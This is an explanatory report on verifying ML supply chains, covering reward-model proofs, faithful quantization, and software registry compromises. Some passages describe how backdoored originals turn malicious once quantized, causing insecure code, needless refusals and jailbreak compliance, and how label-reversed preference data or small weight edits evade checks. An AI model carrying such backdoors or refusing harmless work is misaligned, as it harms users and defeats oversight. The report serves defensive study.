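holds for all $u$ and $v$, including values that don't correspond to any row or column. If even one entry of $C$ is wrong, the equation fails at almost every point, so one check at a random point is enough. A standard protocol spares the verifier from adding up the sum. The company uses lookup tables for steps such as exponentials, then proves that the weights in all these steps match the commitment.

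Liao and colleagues tested reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on texts of 128 to 1,024 tokens, using one A100 graphics processor. Producing a complete proof took between 49.8 seconds, for the smallest model on 256 tokens, and 206.1 seconds, for the largest on 512. Three quarters of the 206.1 seconds went into tying the weights to the commitment. Checking a proof took 1.94 to 5.11 seconds.

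They also tried 13 kinds of tampering on three of the model and length combinations, including swapped weights and replayed requests, and the verifier rejected all of them. A more generic proof, tested on two very small models, still passed after they substituted a different request, model or configuration, because it covered the calculation but did not tie it to any of these.

The proof applies to the whole-number version of the model rather than the original. Across 200 comparisons per setting, the two versions ranked the same answer higher between 93.5% and 99% of the time, and they differed more often on longer texts.

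Proving every score in a training run would be impractical. At 206 seconds per proof, 100,000 answers would take one such machine about 240 days. A customer could instead collect all the scores and then demand proofs for a random 300, which would take about 17 hours. As with reading a sample of 300 pairs, that would probably be enough to catch a cheaper model used for 1% of the answers. Liao and colleagues designed the system for such delayed audits, in which customers use a score provisionally and get the proof later.

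VRMaaS also does not cover the first step of the calculation, in which the software splits the text into tokens and converts them to numbers, so a changed tokenizer could still distort a score that has a valid proof. The proof does not cover how the company trained the model either, so it would succeed just as well for a reward model trained on 60,000 reversed labels.

The team in the running example has the reward model's weights, so it can check their digest and compute the scores itself. For a team that buys scores, VRMaaS would support one claim about the policy training job: that the scores came from the committed reward model.

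Proofs can also cover training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) combines records of which datasets a fine-tuning run may use with proofs of which batches and updates it actually used. According to the paper, verifying training means little without credible claims about the data, and people still have to make those claims.

### What government agencies recommend

In May 2025, the NSA and five other agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*, joint guidance that explicitly mentions RLHF data. The agencies recommend that organizations sign the original dataset with a quantum-resistant algorithm, and that whoever revises the dataset sign the revision. If the publisher's staff corrected 2,000 of the 60,000 labels, the person responsible would sign the new version.

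The agencies also recommend:

- a signed, append-only record of changes to the data, so that no single party can alter it unnoticed;
- a signature on each dataset when an organization takes it in;
- a check of the stored data's certificate at every training run, and an immediate stop if the check fails;
- secure enclaves, a form of trusted hardware, for processing data.

The agencies also advise users to consider requiring anyone who supplies a dataset or model to certify formally that it is free from *known* compromised data. A supplier who had never looked for poisoned data could truthfully sign such a certificate, so it is more useful when it comes with details of the search. The agencies say suppliers should ideally describe their filtering and provide test results, but they call filtering a best-effort task and say it's impractical to prescribe exact methods.

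This guidance consists of best practices, not legal requirements. Among the later documents, the Coalition for Secure AI's recommendations come from industry, and the IETF texts are drafts. SLSA's *Tracks* lists version 1.2 as the current edition. Version 1.2 added a set of levels for how projects control changes to source code, and these levels could apply to the publisher's training script.

### Whether a record of claims is worth having

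Critics can fairly object that provenance shows where data came from but not whether the data are good. Every attestation in a complete chain can be valid even if the annotator was dishonest. Attestations may even do harm if a team sees level 3 next to a model's name and skips tests it would otherwise have run.

The usual reply is that attestations narrow an investigation and establish who was responsible. Suppose the team's policy starts complying with harmful requests. $A_1$ and $A_2$ give the team a short list of possible causes: two starting checkpoints, two sets of code, the prompts and two collections of pairs. The team can retrain without the public collection and see whether the behavior disappears. If that collection is the cause, other teams can search their attestations for its digest to find the models they need to retrain. Google made a similar argument in 2023 about flaws in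 training software.

This reply is only as reliable as the records. If they omit an input, anyone using them to trace a problem will miss it too, and Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's results suggest that such omissions are common. Holding someone responsible also depends on who signed. A company that signs a false statement about its annotators risks its reputation and possibly a contract, but someone using an anonymous account can disappear.

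Before training, attestations also let a team reject a reward model if its records list a dataset that has since been withdrawn, or if its publisher won't name the dataset. They can't show which of two well-documented datasets is poisoned, so the team still has to examine the preference pairs and test the models.

None of these designs or studies includes a count of preference datasets with attestations. The nearest evidence is Schorlemmer and colleagues' count of signed models, which suggests that such datasets are rare, since few publishers signed their files and an attestation takes more work than a signature. For most downloads, the team will have to start the record itself by signing the digest of what it received, along with the source and the date. It can then trace its own models back to the download, but no further.

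## Faithful conversion: whether a quantized or reformatted copy matches the original

Suppose the reward model in the running example has 8 billion parameters and takes up 16 GB at 16 bits per weight. The mirror also offers a 4-bit copy of about 5 GB, made by somebody else, and the team considers using it to save time on its slow connection. The publisher signed only the 16 GB version, so the smaller copy can't match any digest in the publisher's manifest.

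Converted copies are common. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) counted more than 70,000 shared models in the most popular family of GGUF formats, with over 100 million downloads. In the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project*, one supporter calls safetensors a de facto standard for distributing open-weight models, so many older pickle checkpoints now have a converted copy.

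A conversion is faithful if the copy is exactly what the stated transformation produces from the stated original. A faithful copy can still behave a little differently from the original, but only because of that transformation. For example, rounding a reward model's weights to 4 bits changes its scores.

### Conversions that keep every value

Moving a checkpoint to safetensors changes how the file stores its tensors but not the values in them. Converting a dataset to Parquet keeps the text and labels but groups them by column and compresses them. A team that has the original can check either conversion by loading both versions and comparing their contents, which takes seconds for 60,000 preference pairs. The comparison would also catch an accidental bug, such as a script that swaps the "chosen" and "rejected" columns and so reverses every label.

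Hugging Face runs a free service that converts checkpoints to safetensors, then reloads the new file and stops if any tensor differs from the original. A team making its own comparison may find that the new file appears to lack a tensor. This is harmless if the model uses the same tensor under two names, because the service keeps one name and records the other in the file's metadata.

Real faults also occur. On the service's Hugging Face discussion page, one user reported that converting a Llama 2 model had changed its output, and another reported that a converted copy was missing a weight.

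### Why the converter's signature is not enough

Quantization discards information, so the team can't compare a 5 GB 4-bit copy with the 16 GB original value by value. A signature from whoever converted the model shows only who made the copy, because someone who altered the weights during quantization could still add a valid signature. That person is usually not the model's publisher, so no signature connects the copy to the original.

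To make that connection, somebody has to repeat the conversion and compare the results. Liu and Tsai write the quantized file $Q$ as the output of a transformation $T$ with five inputs:

$$Q = T(W, \theta, C, M; E)$$

| Input | What it is |
|---|---|
| $W$ | The full-precision weights |
| $\theta$ | The recipe, which sets the number format for each tensor |
| $C$ | An optional calibration file, made by running the model on sample text, that estimates which weights matter most |
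| $M$ | The tokenizer, chat template and metadata |
| $E$ | The environment: the version of the quantizing program, the compiler and its settings, and the type of processor |

A verifier who has all five can check the file by re-derivation, which means running $T$ again and checking whether the new file has the same digest. The idea comes from the reproducible-builds movement, which checks programs by rebuilding them from source. More than 96% of the packages in one Debian release are now byte-for-byte identical when the project rebuilds them under deliberately varied conditions.

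### What publishers of quantized models record

In August 2026, Liu and Tsai surveyed the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories. The 198 with a weight file came from 61 publishers. The researchers chose one file from each of these repositories, preferably in the popular 4-bit format Q4_K_M. They then searched the file's header, the repository's file list and the model card for the inputs a verifier needs: the source weights, the calibration file if the converter had used one, the version of the quantizing program, and the environment.

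None of the 198 files met all these requirements, partly because GGUF has no standard field for the program version or the environment, so no file could have passed on its metadata alone. Publishers could have put this information in their model cards, but only 19 cards listed the release of llama.cpp, the open-source program behind the GGUF format, and none listed the compiler, processor or arithmetic settings. For 44 of the files, which were in formats Liu and Tsai had studied less closely, they hadn't established that the environment affects the output.

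The sources are much easier to find. For 148 of the 198 repositories (75%), the source weights and any calibration file were publicly available, and only the record of the version and environment was missing. This is an upper bound because it counts full-precision weights published by the maker of the declared base model, which for a fine-tuned model may be the parent's weights rather than its own. The number falls to 111 (56%) if the repository itself must include a full-precision file.

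### Why the compiler changes the bytes

The choice of compiler matters even though every compiler is supposed to produce a program that does the same arithmetic. These GGUF formats divide the weights into small blocks. Each block has a scale $s$, and each weight has a small whole number $q$, so that the weight is approximately $s \times q$ (some formats also add an offset). If the scale is 0.05, a weight of 0.37 is stored as 7 and read back as 0.35. The quantizing program searches for the scale that gives the smallest total error in each block.

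During this search the program computes many expressions of the form $a \times b + c$. Some processors can do this in one step and round once, instead of rounding after the multiplication and again after the addition. Merging the two steps is called floating-point contraction, and compilers differ in whether they do it. For example, suppose a computer that keeps only three significant digits computes $1.23 \times 4.56 - 5.60$. In two steps, it would round the product from 5.6088 to 5.61 and get 0.01, whereas in one step it would get 0.0088.

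Real computers keep many more digits, so the scales differ only slightly. But a weight of 0.375 lies halfway between 7 and 8 steps of 0.05. If the scale is slightly larger than 0.05, the program stores 7 and the weight comes back as about 0.35. If it is slightly smaller, the program stores 8 and the weight comes back as about 0.40.

Liu and Tsai quantized the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on an ARM machine and an x86 machine. Ten runs on the same machine always gave identical bytes, but three of the four formats differed between machines. The exception was an 8-bit format that doesn't search for a scale. With floating-point contraction turned off, all four formats matched. This barely affected quality. Perplexity was 10.750, compared with 10.744 for the default build, a difference that could be due to chance.

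Software builds often differ only in details such as timestamps and folder names, which a verifier can remove before comparing. Here the differences are in the weights themselves, so people who convert models have to either turn contraction off or record the environment. A proposal to make llama.cpp turn contraction off by default was still open in September 2026.

### Reproducing published files

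Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight published files to see whether the missing information prevented verification. They chose four repositories from one publisher, which held a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and three smaller Qwen3.5 models, and took a 4-bit and an 8-bit file from each. This publisher discloses more than most, including the llama.cpp release, the full-precision weights and the calibration file. They could reproduce only one of the eight files with the information on the model cards.

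Two details were missing. One was the contraction setting. The other was the recipe, because the publisher had kept some tensors at a higher precision than the standard Q4_K_M recipe does. A verifier can read the recipe from the header of the finished file, but the name "Q4_K_M" on the card doesn't reveal it. For the 4-bit version of the smallest model, the number of matching tensors out of 335 shows that the verifier needs both details:

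| Build on an ARM machine | Standard recipe | Publisher's recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 140 | 193 |
| Contraction off | 260 | 335 |

Given both details, Liu and Tsai exactly reproduced seven of the eight files on x86, where the default build already had contraction off, and five on ARM. Two of the three ARM failures were harmless because the files differed only in how they encoded blocks of zeros.

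The file that failed on both machines was the 4-bit version of the 7-billion-parameter model. Its publisher had used an older llama.cpp release that adapts the quantizing code to the processor of the machine that compiles it. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations, and the best matched 170 of 339 tensors. They never found the right environment, so guessing it is not a dependable substitute for having a record of it.

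When a calibration file was recomputed using the same model and sample text, none of its 186 entries matched the original exactly. The typical difference was about 0.005%, but using the recomputed file changed 141 of the 335 tensors in the quantized model. The publisher therefore has to supply the calibration file and its digest.

Seven out of eight is a promising result for recent files from a careful publisher, but we can't generalize it to all GGUF models. At least three of the 198 surveyed files can be reproduced by guessing the environment, and nobody has measured how many more could be.

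### Accepting copies that are close enough

A verifier who doesn't know the environment could accept any copy that is close to their own rebuild. In Liu and Tsai's tests of this approach, changing only the contraction setting altered 0.22% of the weights in a 4-bit model, typically by 0.014 standard deviations. Tampering with a weight by moving its stored number up or down by one typically shifted it by 0.27 standard deviations, almost 20 times as much. A test that counts large shifts can therefore detect a lot of careless tampering.

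The test has to tolerate the largest differences that untampered environments produce. At that threshold, an attacker could make about 2 million one-step changes among the 1.1 billion 4-bit weights of a small model without being detected. Liu and Tsai needed far fewer targeted changes to alter the model's next word on two of three test prompts, and these were too small for any of their statistics to flag.

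Sharif's proposed attestation format has the same weakness. It records an error tolerance for each layer of a quantized model, and an edit like this one could stay within that tolerance. Exact re-derivation avoids this problem if honest conversion has only one possible output, because changing a single weight then changes the digest.

### Checking a random sample of blocks

Re-deriving only some of the blocks would be cheaper. The converter could publish the root of a Merkle tree over all of them, and the verifier could then request random blocks and recompute each one from the original weights. If a file has $N$ blocks, an attacker has altered $m$, and the verifier checks $k$, the probability of finding at least one altered block is

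$$P = 1 - \binom{N-m}{k}\bigg/\binom{N}{k} \;\ge\; 1 - e^{-km/N}$$

Suppose the attacker altered 1,000 of 1,000,000 blocks. With 3,000 random checks, $km/N$ is 3 and the probability is about 95%. That is only 0.3% of the file, but the number of checks rises quickly when the attacker alters fewer blocks:

| Altered blocks out of 1,000,000 | Checks needed for 95% probability |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 3,000 |
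| 100 | about 29,500 |
| 10 | about 259,000 |
| 1 | 950,000 |

An attacker who knows which weights to change may need to alter very few blocks. The targeted edit in Liu and Tsai's test changed only one row of the model's vocabulary table. That row's 1,536 weights fill 6 of roughly 6 million blocks, so a verifier who checked 3,000 random blocks would have about a 0.3% chance of finding the edit.

Recomputing only a sample of blocks also saves little effort, because the verifier still needs the original weights for those blocks and must download the whole original to check them against an ordinary digest. That download is about 14 GB for a model with 7 billion parameters, and repeating the whole conversion afterwards takes little extra effort.

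The team in the running example therefore gains nothing by doing its own check of the 4-bit copy, because it would have to download the 16 GB original, which it could quantize and use in place of the mirror's copy. Liu and Tsai propose dividing up the work. The converter signs a manifest that lists the input digests and records the environment. Independent rebuilders repeat the conversion and post signed reports of a match or mismatch in a transparency log. The team then downloads only the 5 GB copy and looks up the reports. Until such a log exists, a colleague with a faster connection could do the conversion and send the team the result's 64-character digest.

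### Honest conversion of a malicious original

Re-derivation can only show that a copy was produced from its original. If someone faithfully quantizes a malicious original, everyone who repeats the conversion will find a match.

The danger is greatest when the original looks harmless. Egashira and colleagues showed that an attacker can prepare a full-precision model that behaves normally until an honest third party quantizes it. They tested this on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and five GGUF formats, attacking one format at a time:

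| Behavior | Unaltered model | Attacked model, full precision | Attacked model, quantized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote code with no detected security flaw | 71.5% | 99.7–100% | 13.5–20.0% |
| Refused harmless requests | 0.7% | 1.4–1.7% | 21.7–29.3% |
| Mentioned a brand the attacker chose | 0.1% | 0.6–0.7% | 48.5–86.9% |

At full precision, the attacked model wrote safer code than the unaltered one, so a team choosing between them on test results might pick the attacked one. In another test, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters complied with 8% of jailbreak attempts at full precision and 94% after quantization. The attack could also work in nine formats with a single model, though the effect was weaker in some.

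These results come from models of at most 8 billion parameters, none of which was a reward model. Liu and Tsai ran the published code on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and didn't get a working attack, but they describe that run as preliminary.

A mirror operator can't use this attack on a team that knows the publisher's digest for the original, because preparing the model changes its weights. The attack matters when the publisher is malicious or the original comes from a stranger, and the team should then run its safety tests on the exact quantized file it plans to use.

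Egashira and colleagues also found that adding a little random noise to the weights before quantizing restored code security to normal. They found the right amount by trial and error, and it was ten times larger for one model than for another. The noise also means that nobody can re-derive the file unless the converter records exactly what noise it added.

### When the conversion service is compromised

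The other limit is that whoever converts a pickle file has to open it first, which can run code hidden inside. This applies to Hugging Face's safetensors service, which downloads a checkpoint, converts it and opens a pull request (a proposed change that the repository's owner can accept), as Hugging Face's *Convert weights to safetensors* explains.

Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) identified this flaw in the conversion script. The auditors didn't know whether the hub used the script. For the long term, they recommended opening files in PyTorch's weights-only mode, which accepts plain data and rejects almost everything else, or removing the script. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation prompt, and Trail of Bits marked the problem as resolved.

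A prompt protects someone who runs the script by hand, but not an automated service. Hugging Face's *How to use safetensors* even recommended using the hosted service to keep dangerous files off one's own computer, on the grounds that Hugging Face was equipped to deal with them.

In 2024, HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* reported that the hosted service opened files in the same unsafe way. An attacker who submitted a malicious model for conversion could run code on the service and steal its bot's credentials. The attacker could then propose changes in the bot's name to any public repository, or alter models as other people converted them. HiddenLayer confirmed that it could run code on the live service, but it did not take the credentials and tested lasting changes only on a replica.

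Repository owners had good reason to trust the bot, which belonged to Hugging Face and had made 42,657 contributions. Google had accepted the bot's conversion of an image model with 3.8 million downloads in a month. HiddenLayer found no sign of tampering in that model.

SemanticDiff's *Make using safetensors files automated* describes a change that let transformers, Hugging Face's main model library, look for a converted copy in an open pull request and load it. A user who asked for safetensors could therefore receive weights that the model's owner had never approved.

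HiddenLayer told Hugging Face about the flaw before publishing its report but did not report a fix. By March 2026, the hosted service's code opened files in weights-only mode, which blocks the route HiddenLayer used, though it isn't clear when Hugging Face made this change. PyTorch has since addressed the underlying cause by making weights-only mode the default from version 2.6, as its *BC-Breaking Change* explains. The downloadable script stayed unsafe for longer. Checkmarx's *Free Hugs*, written after August 2024, found that the script still opened files without restrictions and that a user could skip the warning with a command-line option.

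The service compares tensors before and after conversion, but this wouldn't have stopped the attack, since someone who controls the service can disable its checks. If the repository still has the pickle file, a downloader can make the same comparison on a separate machine by opening the file in weights-only mode and comparing its tensors with those in the safetensors copy. This would reveal any substituted weights, including those in copies the service made before the fix.

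## What compromises of package repositories show

HiddenLayer's attack on the conversion service was a demonstration, but attackers have done real harm through package registries, which distribute software libraries much as hubs distribute models. Registry operators and package maintainers often publish detailed accounts afterwards, so readers can work out which of the six premises behind "verified, so safe to train on" failed and which checks would have caught the attack.

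The cases also affect the team directly, because its training machine probably runs dozens of these packages.

### torchtriton: a package from the wrong registry

In December 2022, PyTorch's experimental "nightly" builds needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch hosted alongside them on its own package index. Someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the main Python registry. According to PyTorch, the standard installer, pip, gave PyPI precedence when both indexes had a package of that name, so users received the malicious version.

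The malicious package sent private files and system information to its creator. It affected people who installed the Linux nightly builds with pip between December 25 and 30. PyTorch learned about it on December 30, but did not state in its notice how many installations there were or who noticed the problem. The code ran only when a program imported the package, which PyTorch did not do by default. According to Wiz (2022), the uploader said they had no malicious intent and had deleted the data.

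PyPI computed its digest from the stranger's upload, so the digest matched the file even though the file did not come from PyTorch. Nobody had altered a file in transit or broken into an account. A digest recorded from PyTorch's own index would have exposed the substitution, as would a signature check that required PyTorch as the signer.

PyTorch renamed the dependency and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat. A team whose software searches for models in both an internal store and a public hub could have the same problem, because a stranger could upload a reward model to the hub under the internal one's name.

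### XZ Utils: a backdoor from a trusted maintainer

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most Linux distributions. A co-maintainer who had earned the project's trust through earlier contributions put a backdoor into two releases in 2024. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) dates version 5.6.0 to late February and 5.6.1 to March 9, and warns that the code could compromise remote logins over SSH.

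The backdoor remained public for about five weeks, until a software developer found it while investigating something else. *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) reported on March 29 that SSH logins on Freund's Debian system were using a lot of processor time. He first suspected Debian's copy of the package, then traced the fault to the XZ project itself. Linux Compatible notes that most of the affected distributions were very new or updated continuously, and that many servers on older stable versions were therefore unaffected. Nobody knows how many machines installed the bad releases.

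Signatures gave no protection. Liguori (2024), in a reply on the same mailing list, concluded that the attacker clearly had the project's signing key and could have altered older releases too. Debian's own signature was also accurate, but the source code Debian had built and signed was malicious. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) explains that Debian builds packages on its own machines from source that approved packagers upload, then signs the result.

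The last premise, that the content is harmless, was the main one to fail. The premise that the artifact was made as claimed also failed in part. Freund found that one portion of the backdoor was only in the release archives, not in the public repository. Someone who rebuilt an archive from the repository and compared it with the released one could have found that portion. However, release archives often contain generated files that the repository lacks, so a difference alone might not have looked suspicious. Most of the malicious code was in the repository anyway, disguised as test files.

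### Ultralytics: a poisoned build cache

Ultralytics makes a widely used Python package for computer-vision models. Between December 4 and 7, 2024, an attacker published four malicious releases of the package on PyPI. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) reports that the releases used victims' machines to mine cryptocurrency and were available for more than 12 hours.

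Many projects build their releases on a hosted service, which caches downloaded libraries and other files so that later jobs start faster. If an untrusted job can write to a cache that the release job reads, an attacker can get code into a release without touching the source repository. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) traces one project's first malicious releases to a cache poisoned in this way. The attacker uploaded the second round with an API token (a long-lived credential for uploading) that the project had never revoked.

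The first releases had valid attestations. Glenn Jocher of Ultralytics initially said the attack had bypassed PyPI's provenance signing. According to Socket, William Woodruff of Trail of Bits disagreed because the project's own workflow had produced the releases and the attestations correctly recorded that. The attestations also gave investigators a signed timestamp and the exact source version, which supported the theory of a poisoned cache. The second round of releases had no attestations and no matching activity in the source repository, so investigators could tell that the attacker had published them with a token.

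A PyPI attestation names the workflow that uploaded a file but doesn't list everything the build read. The cache used in the first round was therefore an undeclared input, like those Mukhopadhyay and Nalla found in machine-learning pipelines, but malicious. Rebuilding the package without the cache would have produced a different file. Rejecting releases without attestations would have stopped the second round but not the first.

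### Shai-Hulud: malware that published itself

npm is the main registry for JavaScript packages, and GitHub runs it. On September 14, 2025, GitHub learned of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through maintainers' accounts. The worm stole credentials from machines that installed an infected package, and it could use them to infect more packages. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* says GitHub removed more than 500 compromised packages and blocked new uploads that contained known traces of the malware. It doesn't give the exposure time for each package or the number of machines affected.

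Every infected release came from the right account, but the account's owner had not published it. Nesbitt points out that a release uploaded with a stolen token gets the same registry signature as a genuine one. A signature from the maintainer could have helped, but only if the maintainer kept the key somewhere the worm couldn't reach, because the worm could have stolen a key on the infected laptop along with the other credentials.

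### LiteLLM and TanStack in 2026

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets programs call language models from many companies through one interface. In March 2026, an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner, gave an attacker a token for uploading LiteLLM to PyPI. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) dates the Trivy compromise to March 19, two malicious LiteLLM releases to March 24, and two malicious releases of telnyx, a package for a communications service, to March 27. The malware collected credentials and files from machines that installed it.

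PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives unusually exact times:

| Package | Upload to first report | First report to quarantine | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 12 min | 2 h 32 min |
| telnyx | 1 h 45 min | 1 h 57 min | 3 h 42 min |

People and automated systems downloaded the malicious LiteLLM releases more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installations a minute, or around 258,000 in two and a half hours. PyPI therefore estimates that 40% to 50% of installations requested the newest version instead of a specific one. The 119,000 figure counts downloads, so the number of affected machines could be much lower.

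On May 11, 2026, an attacker compromised TanStack, a family of libraries for building websites. The maintainers' advisory, OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), reports that the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. One of these packages is downloaded more than 12.7 million times a week, according to CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*. As in the Ultralytics attack, the attacker poisoned a build cache.

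TanStack had no long-lived upload token to steal because it used trusted publishing, in which a build service proves its identity to the registry and receives a short-lived credential. Malicious code running inside the build obtained that credential, so npm accepted the releases as TanStack's own. CybelAngel reports that the releases carried valid SLSA provenance and calls this the first documented case of malicious npm packages doing so. The provenance correctly identified TanStack's workflow, but that workflow was running the attacker's code. SLSA's level 3 requires a build platform to keep jobs from influencing each other, but the shared cache allowed one job to influence another.

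An outside researcher published a detailed warning about half an hour after the first upload. TanStack's *Postmortem* attributes part of this speed to luck, because the malicious code broke the project's tests, which drew attention to it. Removing the releases took longer because npm generally doesn't let maintainers delete a version that other packages depend on. TanStack had to ask npm's staff to do it, which added hours. When TanStack wrote the postmortem, it didn't know how many people had installed the malicious versions.

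### Which checks would have caught the attacks

The table shows whether each check would have stopped a user from installing the malicious files. Rebuilding here means producing the package from its public source in a clean environment and comparing its bytes with those of the distributed package.

| Case | Registry's digest | Publisher's signature or attestation | Rebuilding from source | Waiting three days |
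|---|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton | No | Yes, if PyTorch had signed its package | Yes | Only at first |
| XZ Utils | No | No | In part | No |
| Ultralytics, poisoned cache | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ultralytics, leftover token | No | Yes, because attestations were missing | Yes | Yes |
| Shai-Hulud | No | Only with a key the worm couldn't reach | Probably | Probably |
| LiteLLM and telnyx | No | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
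| TanStack | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The entry for LiteLLM and telnyx is "probably not" because both projects adopted trusted publishing only after the attack. Their earlier releases presumably had no attestations, so a release without one wouldn't have looked unusual. The answers on rebuilding assume that an honest rebuild produces identical bytes, which is still not true of many packages.

Five of the six incidents came through a maintainer, a stolen credential or a build system. The registry's digest matched in all six, so a check against that digest would have passed. These cases can't show where most of the damage came from, because only PyPI published a download count and nobody has measured the harm across them. They are also well-known incidents with good documentation, not a random sample.

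An integrity check with an older reference digest would have worked much better. A lock file records the exact version of each package a project uses, and often its digest. In every case except torchtriton, the attacker published new versions and left the old ones unchanged, so a project with a lock file was safe until it updated. PyPI's estimate suggests that at least half of LiteLLM's installations avoided the attack because they requested a fixed version. For torchtriton, a lock file with the digest of PyTorch's genuine package would have caused an error.

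Pinning a version number without a digest would have been enough to avoid the LiteLLM compromise, but it wouldn't protect the team from its mirror, because the mirror's operator can put a different file under an old version number.

### Attacks that nobody hears about

None of these attackers tampered with a mirror, but this is weak evidence that mirrors are safe. If a routine digest check stops a tampered download, the user sees an error, deletes the file and tries again. The user may never learn of the attack, and nobody writes a postmortem.

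Suppose attackers made 100 attempts through mirrors and 100 through stolen accounts, and digest checks stopped 95 of the mirror attempts but none of the account takeovers. There would be 5 successful mirror attacks and 100 account takeovers to report. Because the checks had stopped most of the mirror attacks, a count of published incidents would make them look unnecessary.

Successful mirror attacks can also be harder to notice. Anyone could download and inspect the malicious LiteLLM release, but if a mirror sent an altered file to only one team, researchers who scan the public registry would find nothing wrong.

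Many package managers would not stop such an attack. In *Package managers have an integrity problem*, Ryan (2026) tested 25 package managers, with their default settings, against a simulated attacker who had no signing keys but controlled the registry server and used it to insert malicious code into genuine packages.

| Protection against altered packages | Package managers |
|---|---|
| Checked every package | 2 (Go and vcpkg) |
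| Checked packages if the project had a lock file | 9 |
| Needed a lock file and extra steps | 5 |
| Did not check with a lock file, or had no suitable one | 9 |

Of the 25 package managers, only Go's checked signatures by default. Six others could check them with extra configuration, and the remaining 18 had no signatures or lacked complete code for checking them. Pip, which many machine-learning teams use, needed extra steps to check digests.

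Ryan expects attackers to turn to the registries themselves if the current reforms make developers harder to compromise. Digest and signature checks would have missed nearly every case above, but they could become much more valuable if he is right.

### What the registries changed

PyPI introduced trusted publishing in April 2023. RubyGems followed that December, and the registries for Rust, JavaScript and .NET between July and September 2025. Without long-lived tokens, the second round of the Ultralytics attack and the LiteLLM attack would have been much harder. But attackers can still take over the workflow that publishes the package, as they did at TanStack. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported another compromised package with valid provenance that September.

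npm's version also had a design flaw. It tied publishing permission to a source repository's name instead of its permanent identifier, much like the reusable account names that Unit 42 found on Hugging Face. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, puts the number of exposed packages at more than 1,500, with 10 million downloads. According to Nesbitt, npm now cancels a permission after 48 hours if nobody has validated it.

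Attestations have so far been more useful for investigating attacks than for preventing them. PyPI made them generally available in November 2024, and npm has created them by default for trusted publishing since July 2025. They helped explain the Ultralytics attack within days. But they can't block an installation unless the installer checks them, and most installers don't.

PyPI has required two-factor login for publishers since the start of 2024. This makes a stolen password less useful, but the Ultralytics and LiteLLM attackers used tokens, which don't require a second factor for each upload. npm's staged publishing, which GitHub introduced in May 2026, holds a release until a person approves it with a second factor. It might have stopped the TanStack releases, but it is optional, and a tired maintainer could still approve a bad release.

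In June 2026 GitHub stopped untrusted jobs from changing the caches that other jobs use, which closes the route the attackers took at Ultralytics and TanStack. npm 12, the next major version, blocks programs that run during installation unless the user approves them. This should slow worms like Shai-Hulud, although malicious code can still run when someone uses the package.

The simplest reform is to wait before adopting a new release. GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, has offered this option since July 2025 and made a three-day wait the default in July 2026, except for security fixes. The exposure times above are the best evidence for such a delay. Three days is about 28 times as long as the malicious LiteLLM releases stayed available, and about 19 times as long as the telnyx ones did. A three-day wait would not have protected users from the XZ Utils compromise, which took five weeks to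 find.

Waiting to install a new release works only if somebody else inspects the package during the delay. If everyone waited three days and nobody scanned new releases, users would discover the same malware three days later. In practice, security companies and registries inspect packages without waiting for users to install them, and the delay gives them time to do so.

A delay on installing new releases can also fail without anyone noticing. Nesbitt (2026), in *Unfinished Work in Package Security*, describes a contributor to Nx, a set of software development tools, who installed a malicious package 77 minutes after its release in May 2026. The project had set a seven-day delay, but its version of the package manager was too old to support the setting and ignored it. Credentials stolen in the attack contributed to a malicious release of an Nx product a week later.

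There is little evidence about how much these reforms have reduced attacks overall. GitHub's account of its changes up to July 2026 includes no measurements. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) examines which projects adopt or abandon the delay, not whether it prevents infections.

Attacks have continued. In August 2026, TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reported a new variant of Shai-Hulud that spread through compromised GitHub accounts. It poisoned more than twice as many packages as GitHub removed in September 2025. This doesn't prove that the reforms failed, since several were only weeks old, some are optional, and the two counts come from different organizations.

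### Where models differ from packages

Software packages are a good comparison for how files reach the team, because stolen tokens, reused names and poisoned caches would work the same way whether the file contains code or preference pairs. The comparison is much less reliable for what happens after the download.

A compromised package can be easier to notice than a compromised dataset. The XZ backdoor slowed down logins, and the TanStack malware broke tests. Malware that steals credentials also has to read files and send data somewhere, which scanners can look for. Reversing the labels on preference pairs has none of these effects. A three-day delay is much less useful for a dataset because anyone is unlikely to discover the problem in that time, although it still allows time for news of a stolen account.

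Automatic scanning is also harder for models. GitHub says people publish more than 30,000 packages a day on npm, and that hundreds of these contain malicious code. It scans every version and has a person review the detections, because even a 1% false-alarm rate would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day. The detector Bulut tested on language models had a false-alarm rate of 2.2%, which would mean about 660 false alarms a day at npm's volume. A reviewer can often tell what a suspicious program does by reading it, but has no comparable way to confirm whether flagged weights contain a backdoor.

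Rebuilding would have caught several of the software attacks, but most training runs can't be reproduced byte for byte. If an attacker poisoned the publisher's cache so that the training job read different preference pairs, the publisher couldn't detect this by retraining and comparing the reward models' bytes, because they would differ even without an attack. Rebuilding would still work for steps that don't involve training, such as merging the dataset.

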